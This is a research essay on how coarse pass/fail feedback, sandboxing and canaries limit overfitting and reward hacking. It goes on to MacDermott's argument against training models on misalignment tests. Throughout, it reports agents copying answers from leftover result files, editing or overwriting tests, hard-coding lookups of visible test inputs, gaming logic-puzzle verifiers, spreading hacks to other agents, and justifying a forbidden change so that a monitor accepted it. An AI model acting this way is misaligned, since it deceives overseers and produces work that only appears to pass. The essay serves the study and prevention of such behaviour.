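A confidence value shows how close a submission came to being accepted or rejected, so a learner can tell whether a small change helped even if the verdict stays the same. Security researchers have studied these graded signals in image classifiers, which can return a probability for each category, and in biometric matchers, which compare a fingerprint or face with a stored template. The attackers in these studies try to copy a model, reconstruct a template or find an input that the system gets wrong. Finding such an input resembles exploiting a flaw in an evaluator more than fitting sampling error.

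Rounding the values has had mixed results. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports that rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened attempts to copy some types of model. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding to two decimals made almost no difference, and the copies' best accuracy even rose by 0.55 per cent on average. Rounding to one decimal weakened the copying but did not stop it. This is not very surprising, because a classifier with ten categories still returns ten rounded values for every query.

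Withholding most of the values did not stop the attacks either. In *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), a classifier with 1,000 categories returned probabilities for only the top ten. Attackers made it report a wrong category of their choice for 95.5 per cent of the images, using an average of 104,342 queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) also considers a classifier that returns only its top category, without probabilities. The attacker takes 50 samples to replace each missing score. Each step of the search therefore takes many more queries when the score is hidden, but the search can continue.

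Limits on the number of queries are considered more effective. A budget of fifty submissions is about 2,000 times smaller than the average of 104,342. According to *Security in biometric systems* (2020), searches guided by a matcher's scores usually need so many comparisons that capping the number almost eliminates such searches. *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System* (2018) recommends locking the system for a random period after a set number of failures.

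If a matcher returns only "accept" or "reject", an attacker who knows nothing about the template has to guess at random. *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (2023) gives the median number of tries needed as about −ln 2/ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that each try succeeds. The median is about 6,900 tries when p is one in 10,000, and about 693,000 when p is one in a million.

These counts don't carry over directly to a coding agent. The agent has a specification and a good idea of how people write tests, so it starts much closer to an acceptable program than a random fingerprint is to a stored one. The security record does support the narrower conclusion that coarsening a graded signal is weak protection when queries are easy to make and unlimited.

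Stopping the learner from adapting its queries to earlier scores doesn't help much either. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection* (2026) reviews methods that reconstruct a biometric template from similarity scores, and some of them don't adapt their queries. The voting attack on the coin tosses also needs hardly any adaptation.

### What a single bit gives away through its timing

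Even a yes-or-no answer can leak extra information through its timing. Suppose the evaluator runs the 1,000 tests in a fixed order, takes a tenth of a second for each and stops at the first failure. If "fail" arrives after 41.3 seconds, the delay reveals that test 413 failed and the 412 before it passed. The position of the first failure carries up to about 10 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for the verdict itself. Always running every test and answering after a fixed delay prevents this leak.

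Hardware can leak in similar ways. *Security Vulnerabilities Against Fingerprint Biometric System* cites an attempt to recover stored fingerprints from the measurable activity of matchers built into smart cards.

### Files within reach

Limiting the score is pointless if the learner can read the answer key. In Wahi's early experiments, agents analysed commercial contracts in a workspace that still held result files from previous evaluations. They copied the expected answers from these files and scored 100 per cent (47 of 47 cases). In a clean sandbox, the same agent scored 68.1 per cent (32 cases). Across six sets of test cases, runs with access to the files always scored 100 per cent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent.

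The clean sandbox also removed the agent's tools, which may account for some of the drop. Chance does not explain a difference of 15 cases, because repeating an unchanged evaluation typically changed a result by at most one. One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that it would output the exact string from the answer file.

Longer tasks give agents more time to look for ways to exploit the evaluator. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 20 software tasks on which agents worked for hours, and found at least one attempted exploit on 15 of them. The agents tried to use files with reference answers, hooks that run code during a build, and tools they could overwrite. Some attempts took more than 30 steps, yet they used only 5 to 45 per cent as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. None of them earned any reward, so careful protection can work even when agents look for weaknesses. But *SWE-Marathon*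 also reports that a project called TerminalWrench found exploitable evaluators in more than 15 per cent of the tasks in five other benchmarks.

### Do hidden tests prevent cheating or reveal it?

Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating in ImpossibleBench. Making them read-only helped some models more than others because they cheated in different ways. On one set of multi-file tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79 per cent of their cheating by editing the tests, which read-only access prevents. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. For example, GPT-5 wrote a value that counted as equal to any text a test compared it with. An agent with read-only access can still find tricks like this.

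Held-out tests are less reliable for catching cheats afterwards. *EvilGenie* removed about 30 per cent of each programming problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. It treated a program as suspicious if it passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. On 145 problems with clear specifications, three commercial coding agents produced nine such programs. Human reviewers judged that two had hard-coded answers, three relied on shortcuts that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that had each failed just one held-out test. The check also missed three other shortcuts, mentioned earlier, that passed every test.

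Language models that read the programs did better. GPT-5 missed none of the known cases on these problems and raised one false alarm. But the reviewers had mainly examined programs that at least one automatic check had flagged, so cases that every check missed would not appear in the count.

ImpossibleBench gives a stricter measure, because every pass on it is a violation. Zhong and colleagues found that language models reading the transcripts caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on tasks with many files. In one case, an agent made a change that contradicted its task and said it was for backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

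Hidden tests detect more overfitting when they differ in kind from the visible ones. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the hidden tests combined features, and the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with program size. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, and the worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent's "compiler" consisted of 2,900 lines that looked up the visible test inputs in a table, which the agent could not have built without seeing the tests.

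The size of a gap doesn't show whether a program contains such a table or just has features that fail to work together. *Countdown-Code* instead uses a monitor that is given the program and both sets of tests, and checks for values copied from the visible tests or fixed answers that would not work elsewhere.

### Several copies, one test

Learners can get around a limit of 50 queries each by sharing what they learn. In the coin-toss example, one learner with 50 random lists reaches an expected score of 55.0 per cent by majority vote. Ten learners that pool their scores have 500 lists and reach an expected 65.5 per cent, although each has kept to its limit.

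The counting bound also depends on whether copies of an agent share their feedback. Suppose twenty copies each receive fifty one-bit answers from the same 5,000 test items. If they share everything, the final program can depend on all 1,000 answers. If they stay isolated and someone submits the best of their twenty programs, that choice adds log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, to the fifty bits the winning copy received.

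| Arrangement | Bits behind the final program | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50 | 6.2 points |
| Twenty isolated agents, best program chosen | about 54 | 6.4 points |
| Twenty agents that share their answers | 1,000 | 26.4 points |

Running twenty agents is therefore fairly safe unless their answers are combined. An evaluator that cannot rule this out should count the total bits of feedback given to all twenty.

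An evaluator can also compare every submission with a single best score for the whole group. With Bertran and colleagues' one-bit ladder and a limit of seven improvements, the bound could rise to about 18 points if twenty agents share their answers and each has its own ladder. If all 1,000 queries use one common ladder, the bound is 6.4 points. However, an agent then learns of an improvement only when its program beats the group's best so far, and the limit of seven improvements applies to the whole group.

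Leaks add up across successive runs in the same way. An AI agent that has been reset starts with only its prompt and its files, but some of the old answers still reach the new run if the prompt contains advice from a person who saw the earlier scores, or if the workspace contains notes from an earlier agent.

Agents may also find ways to communicate that nobody intended, as in the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that OpenAI's agents in that attack seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

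Agents can pass on methods as well as facts about a test. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how reward hacks spread between coding agents. To check the automatic labels, the researchers inspected 400 submissions from experiments with direct transmission and confirmed that all were hacks. A trick that works on every task with the same flaw may take only a sentence to describe, so a limit on bits tight enough to prevent overfitting could still allow that description.

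### Answers learned before the run

Limiting feedback cannot remove what a language model learned in pretraining, whether from the test items or from a published solution. An agent with internet access may be able to look up a solution instead of remembering it. *SWE-Marathon* notes that agents in FrontierSWE, another long-task benchmark, retrieved the original software their tasks were based on.

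Changing the tests can show whether an agent relies on such knowledge. For their multi-file tasks, Zhong and colleagues kept only the altered tests that the published solutions failed, so an agent that merely reproduced a remembered solution would also fail. The method suits a study of cheating, but an ordinary benchmark needs new items with correct answers.

### How to check that the learner is isolated

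Telling agents not to look at the tests or change them is weak protection. Zhong and colleagues told agents in every condition not to modify the tests, and the strictest wording also told them to stop and report a faulty test. This wording reduced GPT-5's cheating on short problems to 1 per cent, but o3 still cheated on 33 per cent. On one set of multi-file tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time under similarly strict instructions.

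The barrier therefore has to be outside the learner, in software or hardware that the learner can't change. Park and Choi put the agent and the evaluator in separate containers on separate networks, with no route between them. The containers shared only the folder that held the agent's website, which the evaluator could read but not change.

Park and Choi also tested the barrier before every run. The evaluator's server held a secret string, known as a canary. First, a trusted computer with access to both sides fetched the string to confirm that the server was working. Then the agent's container tried to fetch it using the server's exact address, and had to fail. Without the first step, the container could have failed only because the server was switched off. The researchers also checked that the container could not read the evaluator's stored results as files. If any of these checks failed,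 the run did not start.

After each cycle, a program searched everything the agent had written for the canary string and would have stopped the experiment if it had found it. It never found the string, which is good evidence that the agent did not copy the evaluator's files wholesale. But the search can't detect an agent that reads a score without copying the string, or one that learns from response times.

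Wahi's method detects a leak by its effects. The answer key for one of the 47 contract cases mistakenly required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no sensible analysis would do. An honest agent could therefore score at most 46, so the perfect scores exposed the cheating. Wahi now plants impossible cases like this one and investigates any score of 100 per cent. The method works however the answers leaked, even by a route nobody has thought of.

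An impossible case can still miss a leak or suggest one that didn't happen. An agent that recognises the case can deliberately get it wrong, though Wahi has not seen this happen. In ImpossibleBench, a few agents passed impossible tests they could not see, apparently mostly by writing programs general enough to handle unexpected requirements. Using several impossible cases with unrelated, arbitrary answers would make accidental passes much less likely.

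The evaluator should also leave these cases out of the feedback it returns, because an optimiser that sees a failure will try to fix it. Wahi describes an example in which, because of a data error, the answer key labelled a contract without the required tax clauses as acceptable. The agent lost marks for correctly reporting the omission. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, and the score went up.

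## Can coarse feedback protect a flawed evaluator?

Coarse feedback can reduce the harm from a flaw in the evaluator, but only while honest work remains the most common way to pass. It doesn't remove the flaw. More test data doesn't either, because it removes only sampling error. A learner that trains for long enough against a flawed pass/fail test can end up passing mainly through the flaw.

### Choosing among 10,000 candidates

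Suppose a language model writes 10,000 candidate answers to a question, and their quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator measures quality exactly, except that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a flaw that adds 10 points to its score. These ten candidates are otherwise no better or worse than the rest.

Without the flaw, the top-scoring candidate would have an expected quality of about 3.9. With the flaw, the top score almost certainly belongs to one of the ten flawed candidates, because even a flawed candidate of average quality scores 10. The winner is the best of those ten, with an expected quality of 1.5.

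Now suppose the evaluator reports only whether each candidate reached a fixed mark. Suppose 1,000 pass, and someone picks one of them at random. All ten flawed candidates pass, so the chance of picking one is 1 per cent. The other 990 have an average quality of nearly 1.8, and the average over all 1,000 is about 1.7. Pass/fail reports give a slightly better average result than exact scores, and they make a flawed pick a hundred times less likely.

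| How someone chooses | Chance of a flawed pick | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if there were no flaw | 0% | 3.9 |
| Highest score | almost 100% | 1.5 |
| At random from the top 1,000 | 1% | 1.7 |
| At random from the top 100 | 10% | 2.4 |
| At random from the top 20 | 50% | 1.7 |
| At random from the top 10 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

A random choice from the top tenth can make any kind of candidate at most ten times as likely as before, so the flawed share rises only from 0.1 to 1 per cent. AI safety researchers call a system that chooses this way a quantilizer. A stricter pass mark selects better honest candidates but also a larger share of flawed ones, so the best mark depends on how bad a flawed pick would be. If each flawed candidate had a true value of −100 points, the top 1,000 would average about 0.7, but the top 100 would average −7.6.

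The result also depends on which single bit the evaluator reports. If it reports whether each candidate beats the best so far, as the one-bit ladder does, a learner that works through all 10,000 candidates and keeps every improvement ends with the highest-scoring one, which is flawed. The rising threshold limits overfitting to sampling error but doesn't protect against flaws in the evaluator. A fixed threshold does, although it leaves a test open to the voting attack.

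Wahi describes a case where a rule of this kind chose a useless result. An optimiser kept rewriting the instructions for a model that graded code from 1 to 5, and the system kept the version whose grades came closest to the reference grades. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned text without any ratings, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. Those 3s were closer to the reference average than the original grader's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted that version. It would have adopted it whether it had seen the exact error or only the word "improved".

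### Training changes the candidates

In the example, the 10,000 candidates exist before anyone chooses. Reinforcement learning instead changes the learner so that it produces more of whatever earned a reward. When the learner is a language model, training usually also includes a penalty for drifting away from its starting behaviour. Write p₀(y) for the starting probability of an answer y, r(y) for its reward and β for the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

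p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

With β = 1 and the exact score as the reward, the 10 extra points from the flaw multiply a flawed answer's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Flawed answers rise from 0.1 to 96 per cent of the output. A reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing multiplies the relative probability of every passing answer equally. If only the top tenth of answers pass, flawed answers never make up more than 1 per cent of the output, however weak the penalty.

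This protection disappears when honest passes are rare. Suppose the question is harder, so that only one honest answer in 100,000 passes, while the flaw still lets through one answer in 1,000. Then 99 per cent of passing answers are flawed, and the pass/fail reward teaches the learner to produce more of them.

The formula also treats each question separately, whereas what a real learner picks up on one task affects how it handles the next. A trick that fools the evaluator may work on every programming problem, while an honest solution may help with only one, so training reinforces the trick more often. A learner that trains until it passes therefore tends to use whichever method is easiest to find.

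### A million one-bit rewards

For an agent with fifty submissions, one-bit answers gave a useful guarantee against overfitting. Reinforcement learning may involve a million attempts, and so a million bits of feedback. On a 5,000-item test, the counting bound would then be 833 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. Restoring the 6.2-point bound would require about 90 million items.

Predictable rewards carry less information, but this doesn't lower the bound enough. If only one attempt in 1,000 passed, a million rewards would carry about 11,400 bits, and the bound on the average gap would still be 89 points.

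Even a much tighter budget would be weak protection against a flaw, because the learner may need very little information to find one. Identifying the one trick that works among 1,000 equally plausible ones takes about 10 bits. Limiting the number of attempts does reduce the chance of triggering a flaw by accident. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering it, fifty attempts have about a 5 per cent chance of doing so, while a million attempts would trigger it about 1,000 times.

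### Binary and continuous rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared a binary reward with a continuous one for training two language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, to make fewer false statements. The binary reward was 1 if a second model found no contradiction between the answer and relevant web pages, and 0 otherwise. The continuous reward, VeriScore, was the share of the answer's claims that relevant web pages supported. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which a language model judges the quality of open-ended answers.

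| Measure | Before training | Continuous reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

The binary reward reduced errors more than the continuous reward did and barely lowered general quality. The smaller model showed the same pattern, with an AlpacaEval score of 38.4 after the continuous reward and 43.0 after the binary one. Chen and colleagues found two ways a model could raise its VeriScore without becoming more useful. It could add true but irrelevant statements, or replace details with generalities too obvious to be wrong.

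The training method, GRPO, may have magnified the reward for these small gains. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose pages support 90 per cent of the claims in four answers and 92 per cent in a fifth. The fifth answer's adjusted reward is 2, the same as if it had scored 100 per cent and the others zero. The two-point gap may reflect only the wording or a mistake by the verifier, but it affects the learner as much as the 100-point gap would. If all five answers contain an error, a binary reward gives them all 0, so it doesn't push the learner towards any of them.

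Chen and colleagues conclude that their method worked because it combined a one-bit reward with a strict condition for earning it: the whole answer had to be free of errors. Training reduced answer quality even when they turned VeriScore into a binary reward, with 1 for any score above one half. When they kept their own verifier but had it rate answers from 0 to 10, the learner exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

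The learner could game this reward too, because an answer that says almost nothing contains no errors. When the penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour was weak, the learner began to write very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

"I don't know" also earned the full reward, so a model could in principle have scored perfectly by never answering. In practice the larger model declined 55 per cent of one set of factual questions, mostly ones it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22 to 40 per cent. Chen and colleagues argue that this happened because keeping the correct answers and declining the rest earned the most reward for the least change in behaviour. Their explanation fits the formula above, in which all passing answers gain by the same factor.

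Chen and colleagues also stopped training when a model's score fell by more than 10 per cent on any test of general ability. Their results therefore don't show how well the binary reward would work over a longer training run.

### Bounded rewards

A reward can also stay continuous but have a ceiling. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replaced a reward model's score r with

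1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the model before training. The new reward rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1.

In the 10,000-candidate example, with r_ref set to zero, the best honest candidate would receive a reward of about 0.98, and a flawed one of average quality would receive 0.99995. The flawed candidate's advantage shrinks from about 6 points to 0.02. But the order of the candidates doesn't change, so someone who picked the highest reward would still choose a flawed one. The ceiling helps only in training, where the size of the difference matters.

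Shaping the reward made a large difference in training. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, on about 33,000 prompts using PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. With the raw score, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. After training, a judge preferred the model's answers to those of the starting model only 0.1 per cent of the time, after a correction for length. With the shaped reward, the figure was 70.8 per cent. Rescaling the score using the lowest and highest values seen so far gave 67.0 per cent. Clipping the score to within one standard deviation of the mean failed completely, perhaps because the permitted range moved up with the mean.

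The ceiling mainly gave Fu and colleagues more time to stop training before the answers deteriorated. It did little to improve the best version reached during a run. One of the four base models they tested, Qwen3-4B-Base, didn't collapse even under the raw score. The benefit was also smaller with GRPO, which already limits how much one extreme score can count. In the study's groups of five answers, no adjusted reward can exceed 2.

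Fu and colleagues attribute the benefit to more stable training. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make those predictions unreliable. The shaped reward can take any value between 0 and 1, so it limits the reward's size but not the information in it. This is a reason to doubt that lower bandwidth explains why coarse rewards sometimes work better.

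A reward can also be coarser because it comes less often. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, review models that score each step of a solution and models that score only the complete solution. They report that scoring the complete solution can work better in reinforcement learning, where step-by-step scores may lead to severe reward hacking, probably because they are noisier. Step-by-step scores are often more effective for choosing among existing solutions.

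### Learners also game pass/fail verifiers

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and the direction each one travels, east or west. The model has to find the underlying rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual verifier checks only whether the proposed rule gives every listed train the right direction, so an answer that just names the eastbound trains passes without stating any rule.

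To detect such shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. After the renaming, a real rule still works but a list of names fails.

The models answered 1,000 puzzles, once each and without any feedback. GPT-5-nano found the rule on 99 per cent of the 250 easiest puzzles and never used a shortcut on them. On the 250 hardest, it found the rule 3 per cent of the time and used a shortcut on 184 of them. About 96 per cent of the answers to these hard puzzles that the usual verifier would have passed were shortcuts. The same thing happens in the harder version of the candidate example, where honest passes become rare while the flaw stays as easy to exploit.

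Some answers disguised the list as a rule by naming individual cars. The full GPT-5 model used only four shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, so a more capable model does not necessarily cheat more. But giving GPT-5-mini more time to reason did increase its cheating, from no shortcuts at the lowest reasoning setting to 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest.

The models received no feedback during the test, so limiting feedback then could not have prevented these shortcuts. They may have learned to take shortcuts in training. Helff and colleagues found shortcuts only in models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, although they had to assume that the closed models were trained this way.

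They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, identically except for the verifier. The copy trained with the usual verifier made real gains until about step 250. After that, its reward kept rising, but its score under the renaming check levelled off. By step 500, its reward was about 3.5 points above that score on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

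Helff and colleagues prevented the shortcuts by changing the condition for earning the reward, without making the feedback coarser. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one small model, but it clearly separates these two possible remedies.

### More information for the evaluator

Training against a reward model can raise the scores it gives while making the answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* showed this in synthetic experiments in 2022, and newer reward models still have the problem. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with a second copy of the same model as the judge. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert. When the Qwen judge had only a prompt to guide its scoring, the stories' scores from Opus began to fall within a few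 hundred training steps.

Ye and Benton then tried two ways of teaching the judge, using the same amount of data for each. One judge learned only the expert's numerical scores, and the other learned the expert's full written assessments. Both gave the story-writing model only a number. With the scores-only judge, the stories began to get worse within 200 steps after every update. With the judge that learned the written assessments, the story-writing model improved as much as it had when Ye and Benton trained it directly on the expert's scores.

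So the information an evaluator receives can matter more than how much feedback it gives. But the second judge also wrote an assessment before giving a score, and that extra reasoning may explain part of its advantage. Ye and Benton made only one or two runs with each method.

### Does a single score leave most of quality uncontrolled?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that a single score makes things worse. In their model, the quality of a piece of work has N aspects, and the evaluation covers only K of them. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among all N. Its motivation to work on aspect i is

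λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the aspect, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here wᵢ is how much the aspect really matters, rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation and λ is the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the evaluation. The uncovered aspects get the least motivation relative to their importance. Wang and Huang prove that the agent therefore puts less effort into them than it should. They acknowledge that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom established the basic result for employees in 1991.

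The proof doesn't depend on how precise the evaluation is, so it applies to coarse feedback too. Wang and Huang also argue that an evaluator that returns a single score has K = 1 however much it examines, because the agent can improve in only one direction and all other directions are uncontrolled. On this view, the remedy is to return more numbers, which is the opposite of narrowing the feedback.

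This step seems mistaken because it confuses the number of scores the evaluator returns with the number of aspects that affect them. Even in Wang and Huang's model, the agent adds everything up and maximises one total. If a single score gives all N aspects their proper weights, an agent that maximises it divides its effort perfectly. One bit can also depend on many aspects. For example, Chen and colleagues' binary reward fell to 0 for an error anywhere in the answer.

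Wang and Huang also assume that the distortion grows as coverage shrinks, which their proof doesn't establish. Suppose ten aspects are equally important, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. Suppose also that λ is one half and every covered aspect has its proper weight, so the ideal is to spend 10 per cent of the effort on each of the ten.

- If the evaluation covers five aspects, the agent spends 16 per cent of its effort on each of these and 4 per cent on each of the others. Total quality is 5.1 per cent below the ideal.
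- If the evaluation covers only one, the agent spends 31 per cent on it and 7.7 per cent on each of the others, and the loss is 3.5 per cent.
- If the evaluation covers only one but gives it ten times its proper weight, the loss is about 45 per cent.

The strength of the incentive therefore matters as well as how much the evaluator measures. This may be why penalizing drift from the starting model, or capping the reward, can help even though neither extends what the evaluator measures.

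An evaluator of open-ended work will always miss something, and a learner under pressure to score well will neglect whatever the evaluator misses. Wang and Huang expect this to get worse as agents gain more tools, because the tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so testing every pair soon becomes impractical. An evaluator can instead test the agent on whole tasks drawn from real use, although it may still miss rare combinations. The learner also neglects unscored aspects less when they improve along with scored ones. Careful reasoning, for example, tends to make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, even if the score covers only accuracy.

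### Hiding what the score rewards

An evaluator can also withhold the rule behind its scores. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830, arguing that candidates who don't know what the examiners will ask have to study everything. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this succeeds. In their model, an employee divides effort between two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer does not. If the employer announces the pay for each task, the employee concentrates too much on the easier one. The employer can instead promise to choose at random which task will pay more, and reveal the choice only after the work is done.

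For example, suppose an employee has ten hours to spend on two tasks, and a secret coin toss decides which task pays 3 per hour and which pays 1. Spending all ten hours on one task earns either 30 or 10, while dividing them equally always earns 20. Both choices earn 20 on average, so an employee who dislikes risk has a reason to divide the time equally.

Ederer and colleagues prove that secrecy is not worth its cost in three situations:

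- The employee has no private knowledge about which task is easier. The employer can then correct for the difference openly.
- The employee doesn't mind risk enough to work on both tasks.
- The employer doesn't benefit enough from balanced work.

Even when secrecy works, the employee bears more risk, and the employer has to pay for that.

The second condition is a problem for AI systems because standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward and so is not risk-averse. Such a learner treats a rule drawn at random each time the same as the average of the possible rules. In the example, both tasks would have an average reward of 2 per hour, so the learner would spend all its time on the easier one.

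A pass mark can restore the incentive to do both tasks. If the learner needs a total of 15 to pass, balanced work always passes and concentrating on one task passes only half the time, so even a learner with no aversion to risk should balance its effort. But if it needs 25, balanced work never passes, while concentrating still passes half the time. A pass mark under a hidden rule therefore encourages balanced work only if such work can reach it. A mark that is too high encourages gambling, just as hard puzzles encouraged shortcuts in Helff and colleagues' tests.

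A learner can also work out a secret rule from feedback if the rule stays the same. In the example, an employee who spends six hours on one task and four on the other earns either 22 or 18, and the exact payment shows which task paid 3. Coarse feedback offers some protection against a flaw here, because it makes the hidden rule harder to work out. With a pass mark of 15, the same employee would pass either way, so the result wouldn't show which task paid more. This protects only details that the learner can't guess, and GPT-5-nano guessed without any feedback that a list of train names would pass.

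Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification, in which people change whatever an automatic system measures to get a better decision. Ederer and colleagues mention retailers who manipulated Google's search results. Many retailers wanted Google to reveal more about its ranking method, but Google responded to the manipulation by revealing less. Hiding the rule also makes things harder for honest retailers, who can't tell which real improvements to their websites the ranking would reward and may work on ones that make no difference.

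## When should a test result be kept out of training?

A flawed test can still be useful if its result never enters training. Training on pass/fail rewards reinforces whatever passed, including exploits of the test's flaws. A developer can instead finish training a model, test it once, and use the pass/fail result, a single bit, only to decide whether to release the model or discard it.

Matt MacDermott argued for this in a March 2025 post about tests for misalignment, which is when a model doesn't pursue what its developers intend. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later post that surveys the dispute, summarises his argument. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers.

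### Discarding failures or penalising them

MacDermott's example has four premises:

- Developers have a list of training ideas, and 10 per cent of them produce an aligned model.
- 90 per cent of aligned models pass the test.
- 90 per cent of misaligned models fail it.
- Every misaligned model that fails has almost the same internal parameters as some misaligned model that passes.

Suppose the developers pick ideas at random, train a model with each and discard any model that fails. Of 100 ideas, ten produce an aligned model, and nine of these models pass. The other 90 produce a misaligned model, and nine of these pass too. So half of the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

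odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

The odds before the test are 10:90, and the ratio of the two pass rates is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds after a pass are therefore 90:90, which is a probability of 50 per cent.

Now suppose the developers add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Under the fourth premise, a tiny change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, so training will probably produce that change before it makes the model aligned. All 90 misaligned models then pass, along with all ten aligned ones. Only 10 per cent of the models that pass are aligned, so a pass no longer helps distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. MacDermott concedes that this figure, unlike the 50 per cent, does not follow mathematically from the premises, because it depends on how the penalty changes training.

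He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first one who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster advertising the prize and showing the sentence, so the first person to respond looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but Bob's candidates can adapt to it.

Discarding models that fail the test only selects among the models that the ideas would have produced anyway. Since 18 per cent of models pass, the developers need 5.6 runs on average to get one that passes, and discarding the failures can make any kind of model at most 5.6 times as common among the accepted models as it was among all of them. If one idea in 1,000 produced a model that was expert at fooling tests, at most about one accepted model in 180 would be of that kind. Training against the test can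 exceed that limit because it changes the models.

### Rare successes and weak tests

The 50 per cent figure depends heavily on the first three premises. MacDermott considers the objection that aligned models may be rarer and tests worse. If only 1 per cent of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 2 × 1:99, or 2:99. This is a chance of about 2 per cent, hardly better than with no test.

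Several weak tests can make up for this if their errors are independent. Five tests of the same quality would raise the odds to 32:99, a probability of about 24 per cent. But if the same deception can pass all five, they provide no more evidence than one test.

Retrying also carries a risk. In the original example, a developer who trains one model and gives up if it fails has a 9 per cent chance of releasing a misaligned model, while one who keeps trying until a model passes has a 50 per cent chance. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* makes a similar point about training. It first models training as a filter that removes every model the monitor catches and has no other effect. The filter raises the chance of getting an aligned model, but also the chance of getting a schemer that the monitor can't catch. The post concludes that, under these assumptions, someone concerned about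 existential risk should almost never train against such a monitor. It also notes that the assumptions leave out a main reason for hope, which is that training may generalise.

### The developer as a learner

MacDermott's calculation treats each idea's chance of success as independent of the others. A commenter on his post objects that ideas probably succeed or fail together, because many will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. The figures in the table are for the same test and the same average success rate of 10 per cent, on the assumption that the developers continue until a model passes.

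| How the ideas are related | Chance that the accepted model is aligned |
|---|---|
| Each idea has its own 10 per cent chance of working | 50% |
| It is equally likely that a fifth of the ideas work and that none do | 35% |
| All the ideas work (10 per cent chance) or none do | 10% |

In the last case, some model will eventually pass even if no idea works, so discarding failures achieves no more than training against the test. The developers should count their failures, because the chance of alignment would still be 50 per cent after a pass at the first attempt but about 1 per cent after a pass that followed two failures.

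Real developers also choose their next idea by looking at what went wrong rather than at random, which makes them learners too. Suppose a model failed a test because it claimed to have finished work it hadn't done, so the developers add examples of honest progress reports to its training. The next model may be more honest, or it may only write honest reports in the situations the test covers. Either way it passes, even though nobody intended to game the test.

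The outcome depends on how often revisions fix the problem and how often they hide it. In MacDermott's example, an independent draw has a 9 per cent chance of producing an aligned model that passes and the same chance of producing a misaligned one that passes, so 50 per cent of accepted models are aligned. If each revision has a 5 per cent chance of fixing the fault and a 15 per cent chance of hiding it, only 25 per cent of accepted models will be aligned. If the two chances are reversed, the figure is 75 per cent. Adjusting the method can therefore beat random retries if the developers understand why the model failed.

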